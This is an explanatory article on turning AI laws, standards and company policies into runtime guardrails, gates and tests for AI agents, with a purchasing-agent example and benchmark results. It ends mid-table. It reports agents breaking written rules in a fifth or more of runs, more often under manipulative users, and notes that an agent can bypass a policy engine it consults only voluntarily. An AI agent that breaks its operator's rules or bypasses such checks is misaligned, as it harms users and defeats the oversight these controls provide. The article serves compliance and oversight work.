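# Turning risk policies and regulations into guardrails and tests for AI agents

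## What laws, standards and company policies ask of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, payment systems or email. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims, write software and buy supplies. The laws, industry standards and internal policies that govern this work when employees do it still apply when an agent does it. In recent years legislators and regulators have added texts about AI itself. Nearly all of this material is prose written for people, who can ask a colleague what a sentence means or notice when it doesn't cover a case.

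People have long translated such prose into rules that computers can apply. Policy engines, programs that evaluate formal rules and return a decision, apply them at scale to access rights and welfare benefits. But *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) points out that these engines are useful only after experts have converted the text into logic by hand, which it describes as slow and error-prone. Agents add further difficulties. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) observes that an agent can look harmless at each step while the steps together produce an unacceptable result. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that a single correct output therefore proves nothing, and that an agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable even if its average score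 is high.

### Basic terms

Koch works through the case of a company that connects an agent to its purchasing systems. The agent can search the catalogues of approved vendors, compare quotes, draft purchase orders and ask a manager for approval. A *tool call* is one request by the agent to a tool, with named arguments. For example, the agent might request a new order with the vendor set to 118 and the amount set to 4,200 euros. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run, such as a catalogue search, three quotes, an order and the confirmation.

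The sentence "Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval", as worded in the company's policy, is a *requirement*. A *rule* restates one requirement in structured form, with its actor (the purchasing agent), action (creating an order), condition (an amount above EUR 5,000), exceptions (none here) and a link to the source. The *policy owner* is the named person or function that decides what the rule means and approves changes to it, here perhaps the head of procurement.

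A *guardrail* is any mechanism that allows, blocks, delays, changes or escalates what an agent does while it runs, such as one that holds a large order until a manager has approved it. Some guardrails are *gates*, ordinary code or logic that decides on a tool call without using a language model. A gate for the spending limit compares the amount with 5,000. When a rule requires interpretation, a *model judge*, which is a language model, can decide whether an input, action or trace complies, for example whether an email to one vendor gives away a competitor's quote. *Policy-as-code* means rules written in a formal language and stored, reviewed, tested and deployed like software. The spending limit might be a few lines in a shared repository, where the finance department signs off every change.

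A *test case* is a situation given to the agent, with a criterion for passing. For example, the agent might be asked to order laptops costing 6,000 euros, and it passes if no order reaches the vendor before a manager approves. The *violation rate* is the share of runs, or of tool calls, that break a rule across many test cases. The two shares can differ a lot, since one run may contain fifty tool calls. A *false block* is a legitimate action that a guardrail refuses, such as an order for 4,900 euros.

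### Law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest law in this field. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act has no separate category for agents, but in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model broad enough to cover them, so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as still preliminary. A July 2026 annex lists "Agentic AI" only as a code that bodies assessing high-risk systems use to declare what they are competent to assess.

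Parts of the Act apply to agents as of December 2026. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as relevant to agents. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 and cover agents that interact with people or generate content.

The articles of the EU AI Act that matter most for guardrails and tests do not apply yet. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 26 sets the duties of deployers, the organisations that use such systems. These articles were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products,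 such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Compliance guides from before July 2026 often still give the old deadline.

An agent that screens job applicants will therefore come under Articles 8 to 15 at the end of 2027. One that orders printer paper usually falls under neither annex, so for its operator those articles only describe good practice. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how much this exemption helps operators of agents. They often replace models, instructions and tools, and the recital on the exemption does not specify whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

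The provider is mainly responsible for meeting Articles 8 to 15. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, while a bank that buys one shares the duties with its supplier. Under Article 26, a financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law meets the deployer's duty to monitor the system.

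The HIPAA Privacy Rule is narrower than the AI Act and fully in force. This US federal regulation limits how health plans, most health-care providers and their business associates may use and disclose patients' health information. It predates language models but covers disclosures made with any technology, so a hospital whose agent emails a record to the wrong person cannot use the lack of a rule on agents as a defense.

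### Standards and supervisors' expectations

Standards are not binding by themselves. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary, and Datla and colleagues note that its companion Playbook offers suggestions that organisations can adopt as needed. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the responsibilities, processes and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. The standard becomes binding when a company promises in a contract to comply with it, or wants to obtain and keep a certificate.

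A typical objective drawn from such standards, in Koch's wording, is to "ensure access is authorized and auditable", which an engineer cannot run as code. Koch argues that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 define no policy language, action schema or execution model, so an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls at runtime. He worked from public descriptions of the ISO standards and did not review them clause by clause, so a particular clause may be more concrete than he allows. His general point would still hold, because a management-system standard addresses the organisation, not the software.

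NIST has since begun work specifically on agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on how agents prove their identity and how evaluators test their security. NIST first asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper on identity and authorisation by 2 April. The initiative is to produce "voluntary guidelines", so they will have the same status as the risk management framework.

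Financial supervisors examine banks against their own guidance, even though it usually isn't strictly law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone further on agents than many supervisors. According to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, MAS issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They take effect on 7 October 2027 and apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, explicitly including agents.

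Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a law firm's summary of the November 2025 draft, lists expectations on oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls across the life cycle and staff capability, all in proportion to an institution's size, its use of AI and its risks. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth* adds that institutions would need ways to detect drift and anomalies, early warning triggers and the ability to deactivate a system. They would also have to decide which changes are significant enough to require revalidation.

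The Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework is specifically for agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight starts and what the institution records when a decision has consequences. SAFR is a potential approach, so institutions can use another.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew its 2011 bulletin and left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of the new text because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, advises banks to rely on their broader risk management practices to determine controls for such tools, and reports that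 the agencies plan to request information on how banks use them. A US bank with a payments agent still has to control it, but the new guidance doesn't explain how.

### Internal policy

An internal policy binds the organisation's staff and, through them, the software they deploy. Management can introduce or amend one at any time. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard v2 (2022) is a published example that applies to the company's own teams. Datla and colleagues used it as the corporate text in their study, alongside parts of the AI Act, the NIST framework and HIPAA. They extracted 140 distinct rules from it, more than from any of the other three.

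Most internal policy sets everyday rules, such as the limit of 5,000 euros. Koch notes that this figure is the organisation's own and that neither ISO nor NIST implies it. Exact numbers tend to come from internal policy because someone in the company knows what an ordinary purchase costs and how many approvals a manager can handle in a day. For an agent outside the high-risk categories, internal policy may also be the most detailed text that applies.

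### Testing, logging and human oversight

These texts differ in legal force but overlap in content. They call for an organisation to test its system, keep records of what the system does and put people in a position to intervene. The AI Act has the most detailed wording. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 9* covers risk management and testing, *Article 12* logs, *Article 14* human oversight, *Article 15* accuracy and robustness, and *Article 26* the duties of deployers. The requirements are set out by subject and leave many details for the organisation to decide.

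| Subject | What the Act fixes | What the organisation still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (Article 9) | Tests before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | The metrics, the thresholds and the number of runs |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | An "appropriate level", which the provider declares in the instructions for use | The level and the way to measure it |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Automatic recording over the system's lifetime; deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months, subject to other law | The events to record, and in what detail |
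| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Competent people with the authority to override the system and a way to stop it safely | Which actions they review, how fast and with what information |

In Article 9's phrase about thresholds, "probabilistic" means that a system can comply without being right every time, which suits agents because their behaviour varies. "Prior" means that the provider has to set the threshold before testing and cannot fit it to the results afterwards. The provider has to choose the metric and threshold itself, as Article 9 does not specify a figure. For example, an agent that sorts job applications might have a rule that no applicant is rejected without human review. The provider could measure the share of runs that break the rule and set a threshold of one in a thousand. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower, it would need about 3,000 independent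 runs without a violation. A threshold of one in a hundred would require about 300.

Article 15 instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that the legislators had none to refer to. El Filali and Bedar find similar gaps elsewhere. Article 55 of the Act, on the largest general-purpose models, calls for evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but gives little guidance on what this involves. The NIST framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but does not specify how much evaluation is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration, in guidance on AI-based evidence for its own regulatory decisions, ties a model's credibility to its context of use and sets no fixed performance thresholds.

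Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help identify risks, support monitoring after the system is on the market and let deployers follow its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual record of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is insufficient where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a trace may show that a manager approved an order but not whether she saw the vendor's name. The paper is arguing for what Article 12 ought to mean, and regulators have not yet had to rule on it. An engineer might still log what the reviewer saw, since recording it takes little effort at the time and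 nobody can reconstruct it later.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the evidence needed to show that they can do this: a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It notes that companies instead point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

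Some requirements are more specific, such as the six-month period and the Article 14 rule that two people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement and border control can be exempt from the two-person check. HIPAA is more concrete overall. In the study by Datla and colleagues, a language model judged 86 percent of the rules from the Privacy Rule testable, compared with 33 percent of those from Articles 8 to 15.

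### Why the drafters left the numbers out

Much of the vagueness comes from the range of systems and companies each document has to cover. Article 9 has to cover both credit-scoring agents and software in medical devices. One violation in a thousand runs may be tolerable in an agent that drafts orders for a manager to check, but not in one that sends out patient records. Koch describes the ISO and NIST documents as technology-agnostic by design. MAS, which has to address large banks and small brokers in one text, calls its approach principles-based. A fixed threshold in any of these documents would be too strict for some readers and too lax for others.

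The other common reason for avoiding prescriptive rules is the speed of change. El Filali and Bedar infer from the texts that regulators held back because they recognize that evaluation is technical, fast-moving and dependent on how each system is built, so a prescriptive rule would soon be obsolete. The American bank regulators came close to saying this when they left agents out of their guidance.

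The AI Act's legislators intended harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies, to supply detail that the articles leave out. European product law usually works this way, and a provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply. According to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union postponed the high-risk duties because of delays in the standards and in appointing national authorities. Some of the missing detail was left out deliberately and will not be added, but some should arrive before December 2027. A company that writes its own metrics today should expect to revise them when the standards appear.

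In the meantime, the work falls on companies. El Filali and Bedar write that the Act makes evaluation a legal obligation without settling what it means technically, and leaves providers to define it while evaluation practices are themselves in dispute. An organisation that picks its own test and pass mark can pick easy ones. The duties to fix thresholds in advance and to declare accuracy in the instructions for use only partly limit this, and neither applies to agents outside the high-risk categories.

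### A control, a test and evidence

Translating a requirement means producing three things: a control on what the agent can do, a test of whether the agent complies with the control in place, and evidence that both worked. For the spending limit, the control is a gate that holds any order above 5,000 euros. The test is a set of purchase requests above and below the limit, with a criterion for each. As evidence, Koch suggests the approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and an approval log that nobody can alter. El Filali and Bedar would also keep the test suite, its thresholds and its grading logic, because an auditor who sees only a pass rate cannot tell how hard the test was.

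Each control needs a test and a record of that test. A gate that reads the wrong field of an order will let every purchase through, and without a test nobody will find out until the invoice arrives. If the company keeps no record of the test, it will have trouble convincing an auditor months later that it tested the gate.

Controls can include design choices and human review as well as automatic gates. Koch's purchasing policy also contains the requirement that supplier ranking "should remain fair, explainable, and contestable", which he considers too open-ended to check automatically before each action. The control for this requirement is the design of the ranking together with human review of exceptions. The test is a periodic audit, and the evidence is the audit report and a register of the exceptions that people decided.

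## Deciding where each requirement is enforced

An organisation can meet a requirement in four ways. It can design the system so that the agent cannot break the rule, for example by giving a purchasing agent no login to the payroll database. It can put a runtime guardrail between the agent and its tools. It can reserve a decision for a person. Or it can let the agent act and audit the results later. Many requirements need more than one of these controls.

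A team that automates a rule requiring judgment will block good actions and let bad ones through. If it has a person check every rule instead, that person will spend time on comparisons that one line of code could make.

Writing a rule into the agent's instructions does not enforce it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts, which guide the model but don't guarantee compliance. The paper recommends hard mechanisms wherever the definition of a policy supports them.

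### Listing the requirements

A team needs a list of requirements before it can sort them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) makes such lists for three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In one of them, τ²-Bench, an agent handles bookings for an airline's customers. The paper treats every sentence of the airline's policy as a candidate requirement, which gives 120 candidates. It keeps 51 of these, leaving out sentences that only give information, such as a note on what a user's profile contains, and requirements that the agent's own behaviour cannot fulfil, such as a ban on storing personal data persistently.

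A company should keep the sentences about the wider system on its list, because it must still comply with them. The ban on storage, for instance, belongs in the design of the database. The company should also split sentences that contain several requirements. For a medical agent, Hong and colleagues split 20 compound entries into 43 single ones, five of which were duplicates.

### Koch's tuple and criteria

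Koch, whose purchasing agent appeared in the previous section, proposed a method in April 2026 for sorting such a list. He rewrites each requirement as a tuple with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For example, a policy may require that only approved vendors receive purchase orders. The actor *a* is the purchasing agent, the action *x* is creating a purchase order, and the resource *r* is the vendor record. The precondition *φ* is that the vendor is on the approved list. The decision *δ* is to allow or deny the order, though other rules might call for escalating, rewriting or just logging an action. The evidence *ε* is a signed record of the decision, and the owner *o* is the procurement department.

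Filling in the tuple exposes gaps early. If nobody can state the precondition, code can't check it yet, and if there is no owner, nobody will notice when the vendor list goes out of date. The tuple has no field for exceptions or for the original sentence, so a team has to write exceptions into the precondition and keep the link to the source elsewhere.

Koch then applies six criteria. A requirement suits a runtime guardrail if the harm has to be stopped before the action happens and software can observe the relevant facts at that point. The rule should be clear-cut and need little social or ethical judgment. Mistakes should be hard to undo, since otherwise a later correction may be enough, and the control should leave clear evidence of what it did. These criteria overlap, and he gives no weights for when they conflict. For example, an email containing a patient's record can't be taken back,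 but whether the recipient needs the record can be a matter of judgment. By default, he would escalate ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person.

The company in his example has five requirements:

| Requirement | Suited to runtime enforcement | Where the control goes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Design: a restricted vendor directory. Runtime: a check of the vendor's ID before the order | Signed trace of the lookup, decision and order |
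| Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval | High | Runtime: an approval gate | Approval token and log |
| The agent may use only the systems it needs for purchasing | High to medium | Design: narrow credentials. Runtime: authorisation of specific tools and actions | Issued permissions, access logs, records of denied actions |
| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audit, human review of exceptions | Audit report, explanation template, register of exceptions |
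| All state-changing actions must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Runtime: logging. Audit: storage and replay | Full trace with actor, tool calls, arguments and results |

Design and runtime controls support each other here. Koch points out that the vendor check is far easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials. An agent that could also browse the web and pay by credit card would have other ways to buy from an unapproved vendor.

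Supplier ranking fails most of the criteria. When the agent ranks three quotes for printer paper, a gate can check those quotes but not whether new suppliers end up at the bottom month after month. "Fair" might mean that the lowest price always wins or that newcomers get a real chance, and choosing between these requires a value judgment. "Contestable" depends on a complaints procedure outside the agent. A ranking is also easier to correct than a payment, at least until the order goes out. A gate could check that every ranking has an explanation, but an unfair ranking can have one too. Koch warns against reducing a broad requirement to a misleading heuristic in this way.

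### A shorter test, and whether people would agree on the answers

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reduce the criteria to four yes-or-no questions. Can the system observe the event before or during the action (O)? Is the rule crisp enough to automate (D)? Is there time to intervene without defeating the task (T)? Can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards (A)? A requirement *r* is a candidate for runtime enforcement if

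O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)

holds, meaning that the answers to O, D and T are all yes. If any of these is no but A is yes, the requirement goes mainly to audit. Rules whose meaning people contest also need human judgment. When nobody can observe the event or reconstruct it later, only design remains.

A check in the right place can still fail if it runs at the wrong moment. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's scenarios, the purchasing agent retrieves an outdated vendor record and sends a normal-looking order to a supplier that is no longer approved, because nothing checks the order when it is sent. In another, a coarse rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase.

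Both papers are proposals. Koch describes his as a position and a method without empirical validation, and the joint paper works through its scenario without new experiments. Koch and Wellbrock concede that their test leaves room for interpretation and call for studies of whether different raters reach the same answers. Until then, a company could have two people sort the same list of requirements separately and discuss any they sort differently.

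Language models can do some of this sorting. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined whether models can distinguish rules that a fixed procedure can settle from rules that need judgment. On unambiguous cases, four models from three laboratories agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But people need the least help with these cases, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

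The paper therefore recommends ignoring the label and writing the check that the rule implies. The check has to read fields that the agent cannot write, and its result has to change when a tester changes those fields but not when the tester rewords the record. A check of whether a manager has approved an order would not meet these requirements if it relied on a comment field that the agent fills in.

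### What a monitor can enforce

Koch's criteria draw on an older theory from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation can enforce only *safety properties*. Whether a run satisfies a safety property depends on that run alone, and every violation occurs at a definite step and can't be repaired by later steps.

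His example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file, and once it has, the monitor blocks every attempt to send. The same rule would stop an agent that has opened a personnel file from emailing someone outside the company. Rules like this need a runtime control because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes, ordinary access rights can remove a whole category of actions but can't take earlier steps into account.

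*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to agents that call tools. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access, because it only needs to store a running total or whether access has been revoked. It cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it must allow or block the payment before the confirmation happens. Allowing the payment risks an irreversible violation, and blocking it would stop agents that would have confirmed. A company could instead require the agent to confirm each payment before making the next one, which a gate can check.

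A rule can have the right form and still be hard to enforce. Ray's example is a ban on emailing personal information to recipients outside an approved list. The gate can check the list, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal information. His guarantee holds only if that judgment is correct.

The monitor also needs enough control over the program to stop it, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. A rule that nobody may wait longer than a certain number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but Schneider notes that no monitor can enforce it, because no monitor can stop time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes a policy engine that the agent consults voluntarily and can skip from one that gives a guarantee because every action must pass through it.

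### Rules about many cases

Some rules concern outcomes across many runs, so no single run can violate them by itself. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of response times. If the mean response time within each run must stay below one second, each run can be checked on its own. If the limit applies to the mean over all runs, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. Most rules against discrimination have this second form when they concern rates. A lender's agent may reject an applicant for good reasons, but one rejection isn't enough to tell whether the agent rejects one group more often than another.

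Privacy rules can have the same structure. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor watching single runs cannot detect, without accepting false alarms, whether an agent's disclosures depend on information outside its permitted purpose. Reliable detection therefore requires comparing runs.

A monitor can get around part of this limit if it follows the whole sequence of decisions and may change individual ones. It can then enforce a numerical cap on the total. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company hiring a bilingual service team. Under the company's policy, the numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 10 percent of the team. The "shield" receives each candidate's language and the hiring software's recommendation, and overturns recommendations where necessary so that the team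 meets the cap at the end of a fixed period.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) adds a target for the long-run average. Its shield intervenes at random, with a probability that grows as the average moves away from the target. The shield can keep the short-term average within a tolerated range with high probability, but it can't guarantee this.

Neither shield would solve the supplier-ranking problem as it stands, because "fair" doesn't specify which groups to compare, what to measure or what limit to set. Someone has to choose these first. A shield also changes individual decisions to keep the overall result within the limit, so a candidate might be turned down for a job because of who was hired before. A company would need to ask its lawyers whether it may do that. For most organisations, a periodic audit is a more realistic control for such rules.

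### How many written rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks, published between January 2022 and March 2026, and found that 85 percent had no requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions. Of the 80 benchmarks, 61 percent stated no requirements, and their designers expected the agent to follow common sense. Another 24 percent gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term.

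Five benchmarks include verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five test agents with a narrow task. Two more include such rules only for particular tasks, and another five provide too little information to classify. A good score on most of these benchmarks would not show a company that an agent complies with any written rule.

The researchers then examined three sets of rules in detail: the airline policy, the CAR-bench policy for an in-car voice assistant, and a policy they wrote for MedAgentBench, whose assistant works with medical records. They asked which rules ordinary code could enforce without relying on a language model's judgment.

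Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 percent: 42 of 51 airline rules, 17 of 18 car rules and 34 of 57 medical rules. Of these, 95 percent needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool call against a database, asking the user for confirmation through fixed code, or replacing the model's reply with a template. For example, code can check that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five rules, all medical, needed more complex methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

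To measure the effects, they ran agents with and without guardrails, always with the full policy in the agents' instructions. The violation rates here are the share of runs that broke at least one rule that code could enforce.

| Tasks and model | Violation rate without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o (50 tasks) | 52% | 36% | 48% |
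| Airline, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 (100 tasks) | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 (300 tasks) | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical with manipulative users, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The violation rate with guardrails was zero in every row because the guardrails reject exactly the actions that the researchers counted as violations. The rates without guardrails are more informative. The agents had been given the rules, but they still broke at least one rule in a fifth or more of the runs.

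Task completion also rose in all four comparisons, which matters because a common worry is that guardrails make agents less useful. The gains were statistically significant in the car and medical tasks but not in the airline tasks, where the test had only 50 tasks and could detect only a large effect. Based on the traces, Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a blocked call returns an error message naming the rule, so the agent can try something permitted instead of finishing with a wrong result.

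The medical tasks also show the effect of design. In the benchmark's original setup, the agent wrote its own web requests to the records system, and its violation rate was 39 percent, or 78 percent with manipulative users. Giving the agent eight specific tools instead lowered these rates to 23 and 62 percent before the researchers added any guardrail, but task completion also fell, from 64 to 59 percent. With guardrails, completion rose to 67 percent, not significantly better than the original 64.

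### How far this applies to a company's rulebook

A compliance officer shouldn't expect code to enforce 74 percent of her own rules, because Hong and colleagues selected the airline and car benchmarks for their verifiable rules, and most benchmarks did not qualify. The agents also had narrow tasks and few tools. The airline agent had 16 tools, whereas an office agent with email, a web browser and shared files can break a rule in many more ways.

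The medical policy is weaker evidence still, because language models wrote it. The researchers first asked a model for verifiable rules, which should favour enforcement by code, and then added rules from an automated hazard analysis. Even so, only 60 percent of the medical rules were enforceable, the lowest share of the three policies. The researchers also left ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules out of the guardrails because they lacked the medical knowledge these required, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. A hospital would have that knowledge but would need to pay for a specialist's time.

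Hong and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because other techniques might enforce more of the rules, which is reasonable for these three policies. A rulebook with more words like "appropriate" and "fair" would have a lower share of enforceable rules, just as the AI Act had a much lower share of testable rules than HIPAA in the study by Datla and colleagues. A share of 74 percent is most plausible for internal policies that consist mainly of limits, permissions and approvals.

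The share of rules that code can enforce also differs from the share of risk those rules address, because a rule about polite language counts the same as a rule about lethal doses. A company should therefore start with the rules whose violation would do the most harm and ask which of those code can enforce.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer current, and newer models may break fewer rules. The airline violation rate fell from 52 percent with GPT-4o to 20 percent with GPT-5. But for payments or leaks of patient records, even a one percent violation rate could justify a simple check, which requires few resources.

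### What remains for people and auditors

The rules that code could not enforce in these benchmarks mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and matters of common sense, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. A company can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can check it. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", though this would refuse a customer who writes "please pay for my hotel". They also suggest enforcing the order of steps through the system's design, by splitting a booking agent into two so that one collects the customer's details before the other asks about the trip.

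Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who work for the AI governance vendor Luminos.AI, raise a broader objection in their opinion article *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They argue that guardrails catch obvious, predefined problems but miss ordinary harm that depends on context, such as plausible but wrong medical advice or decisions that are biased in effect. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, finds unusual cases, but they think it misses most of the risks in typical use.

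They mainly have word filters and similar screens in mind. The objection is weaker against gates on tool calls, because a gate such as a spending limit applies to every order, including ordinary ones. It is much stronger for harm that no single action reveals. For example, a purchasing agent could pass every gate for a year and still rank small suppliers last each week. Burt and colleagues recommend testing and monitoring the system in normal use, and there are few other ways to find such harm. An auditor could compare how the agent ranked large and small suppliers with similar quotes over a quarter, provided the logs include the losing quotes as well as the winning one.

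Audits come after the harm, so they suit mistakes that a company can still correct. When an action is irreversible and the rule requires judgment, a person has to decide before the agent acts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that such review becomes difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, and that the cost of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and escalates one in twenty, reviewing those 100 actions at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. A company that can't spare a full-time reviewer has to narrow what the agent may do, for example by letting it only draft orders, which an employee then sends.

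## Extracting rules from policy text

One person can list the requirements in a short purchasing policy by hand and restate them as rules. But a company that must also follow a privacy regulation, an AI law and a few standards has hundreds of clauses to read, and must check them again after every amendment.

Language models can do a first pass at extracting rules from policy text. In December 2025, Datla and colleagues presented Policy-to-Tests (P2T), a system that reads a policy document and returns a file of structured rules. P2T does not enforce these rules, so an engineer still has to turn each one into a gate, a test case or instructions for a model judge. An error in the file can therefore end up in all three.

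### From document to rules

P2T first removes boilerplate and splits the text into *spans*, each with its section heading, citation and an identifier. Datla and colleagues tried three span sizes and found that whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences gave few duplicates but incomplete rules, because the condition was often in a neighbouring sentence. Sliding windows, which add the neighbouring sentences to each one, led the model to output the same rule repeatedly.

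An optional filter then picks out the clauses that probably impose a duty. The filter is ordinary code that looks for words such as "must", and for actors, deadlines, thresholds, exceptions and cross-references. It leaves less text for the later steps to process, but it can miss duties that lack such cues or span several bullet points.

Parsers that rely on cue words can miss many obligations. Fan and Yao (2026) used such a parser in *Who Gets Heeded?* to extract obligations from US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. On one proposed rule, they found 569 obligations with the parser and another 278, a third of the total, in a second pass over whole sections. The parser had typically missed passive sentences and duties inside definitions.

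In P2T's main step, a language model reads each candidate span of text and fills in a fixed set of fields, guided by a few worked examples. One paragraph can yield several rules, and 21 candidate spans from the AI Act produced 63. Code checks that each record has the right form. A second model checks each record for a missing hazard, an empty scope, evidence that nobody could verify, or a requirement that contradicts its own exceptions. If it finds a problem, a repair model makes the smallest edit that fixes it.

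Three further checks are optional. One rejects rules without suitable evidence. Another rewords the clause slightly and tests whether the extracted rule changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when a "must" has become a "must not".

The third check uses an SMT solver to find conflicting rules. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. For example, if one rule requires an agent to delete customer records after a year and another forbids it to delete any, the solver reports that the rules cannot both hold for the same record. This works only if both rules use the same term for the action, so the solver could miss the conflict if one uses "delete" and the other uses "erase".

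P2T next removes duplicates by merging rules with identical fields, then rules that are very similar in meaning and share a document and scope. Datla and colleagues give an example of two rules from Article 10(5) of the AI Act that P2T merged into one obligation. One rule requires providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. The other requires their records of processing activities to state why they needed sensitive data. The merger is debatable because a provider that explained its reasons in a separate memo might satisfy the first rule but not the second. P2T keeps links to all the original spans, so a reviewer can undo such a merger.

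A model then tags each rule as testable or not, depending on whether it has an objective pass-or-fail criterion. The model also names the kind of evidence needed to check whether the rule was followed, such as inputs and outputs, logs, configuration, access records or a signed statement. For rules that can be checked from inputs and outputs, P2T writes harmless example prompts that should pass and adversarial ones meant to provoke a violation.

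### One HIPAA clause in the schema

The marketing clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) shows what goes into the fields. It belongs to the HIPAA Privacy Rule, and the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists no amendment to that section since 2013. Under the clause, a hospital or health plan generally needs a patient's authorisation to use health information for marketing. If a third party pays it for the marketing, the authorisation must mention this. The payment rule could look like this in P2T's schema:

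| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule ID | HIPAA-508-a-3-ii |
| Source | 45 CFR 164.508(a)(3)(ii), with the span's identifier |
| Scope: actor | Covered entity, such as a hospital or health plan |
| Scope: data domain | Protected health information |
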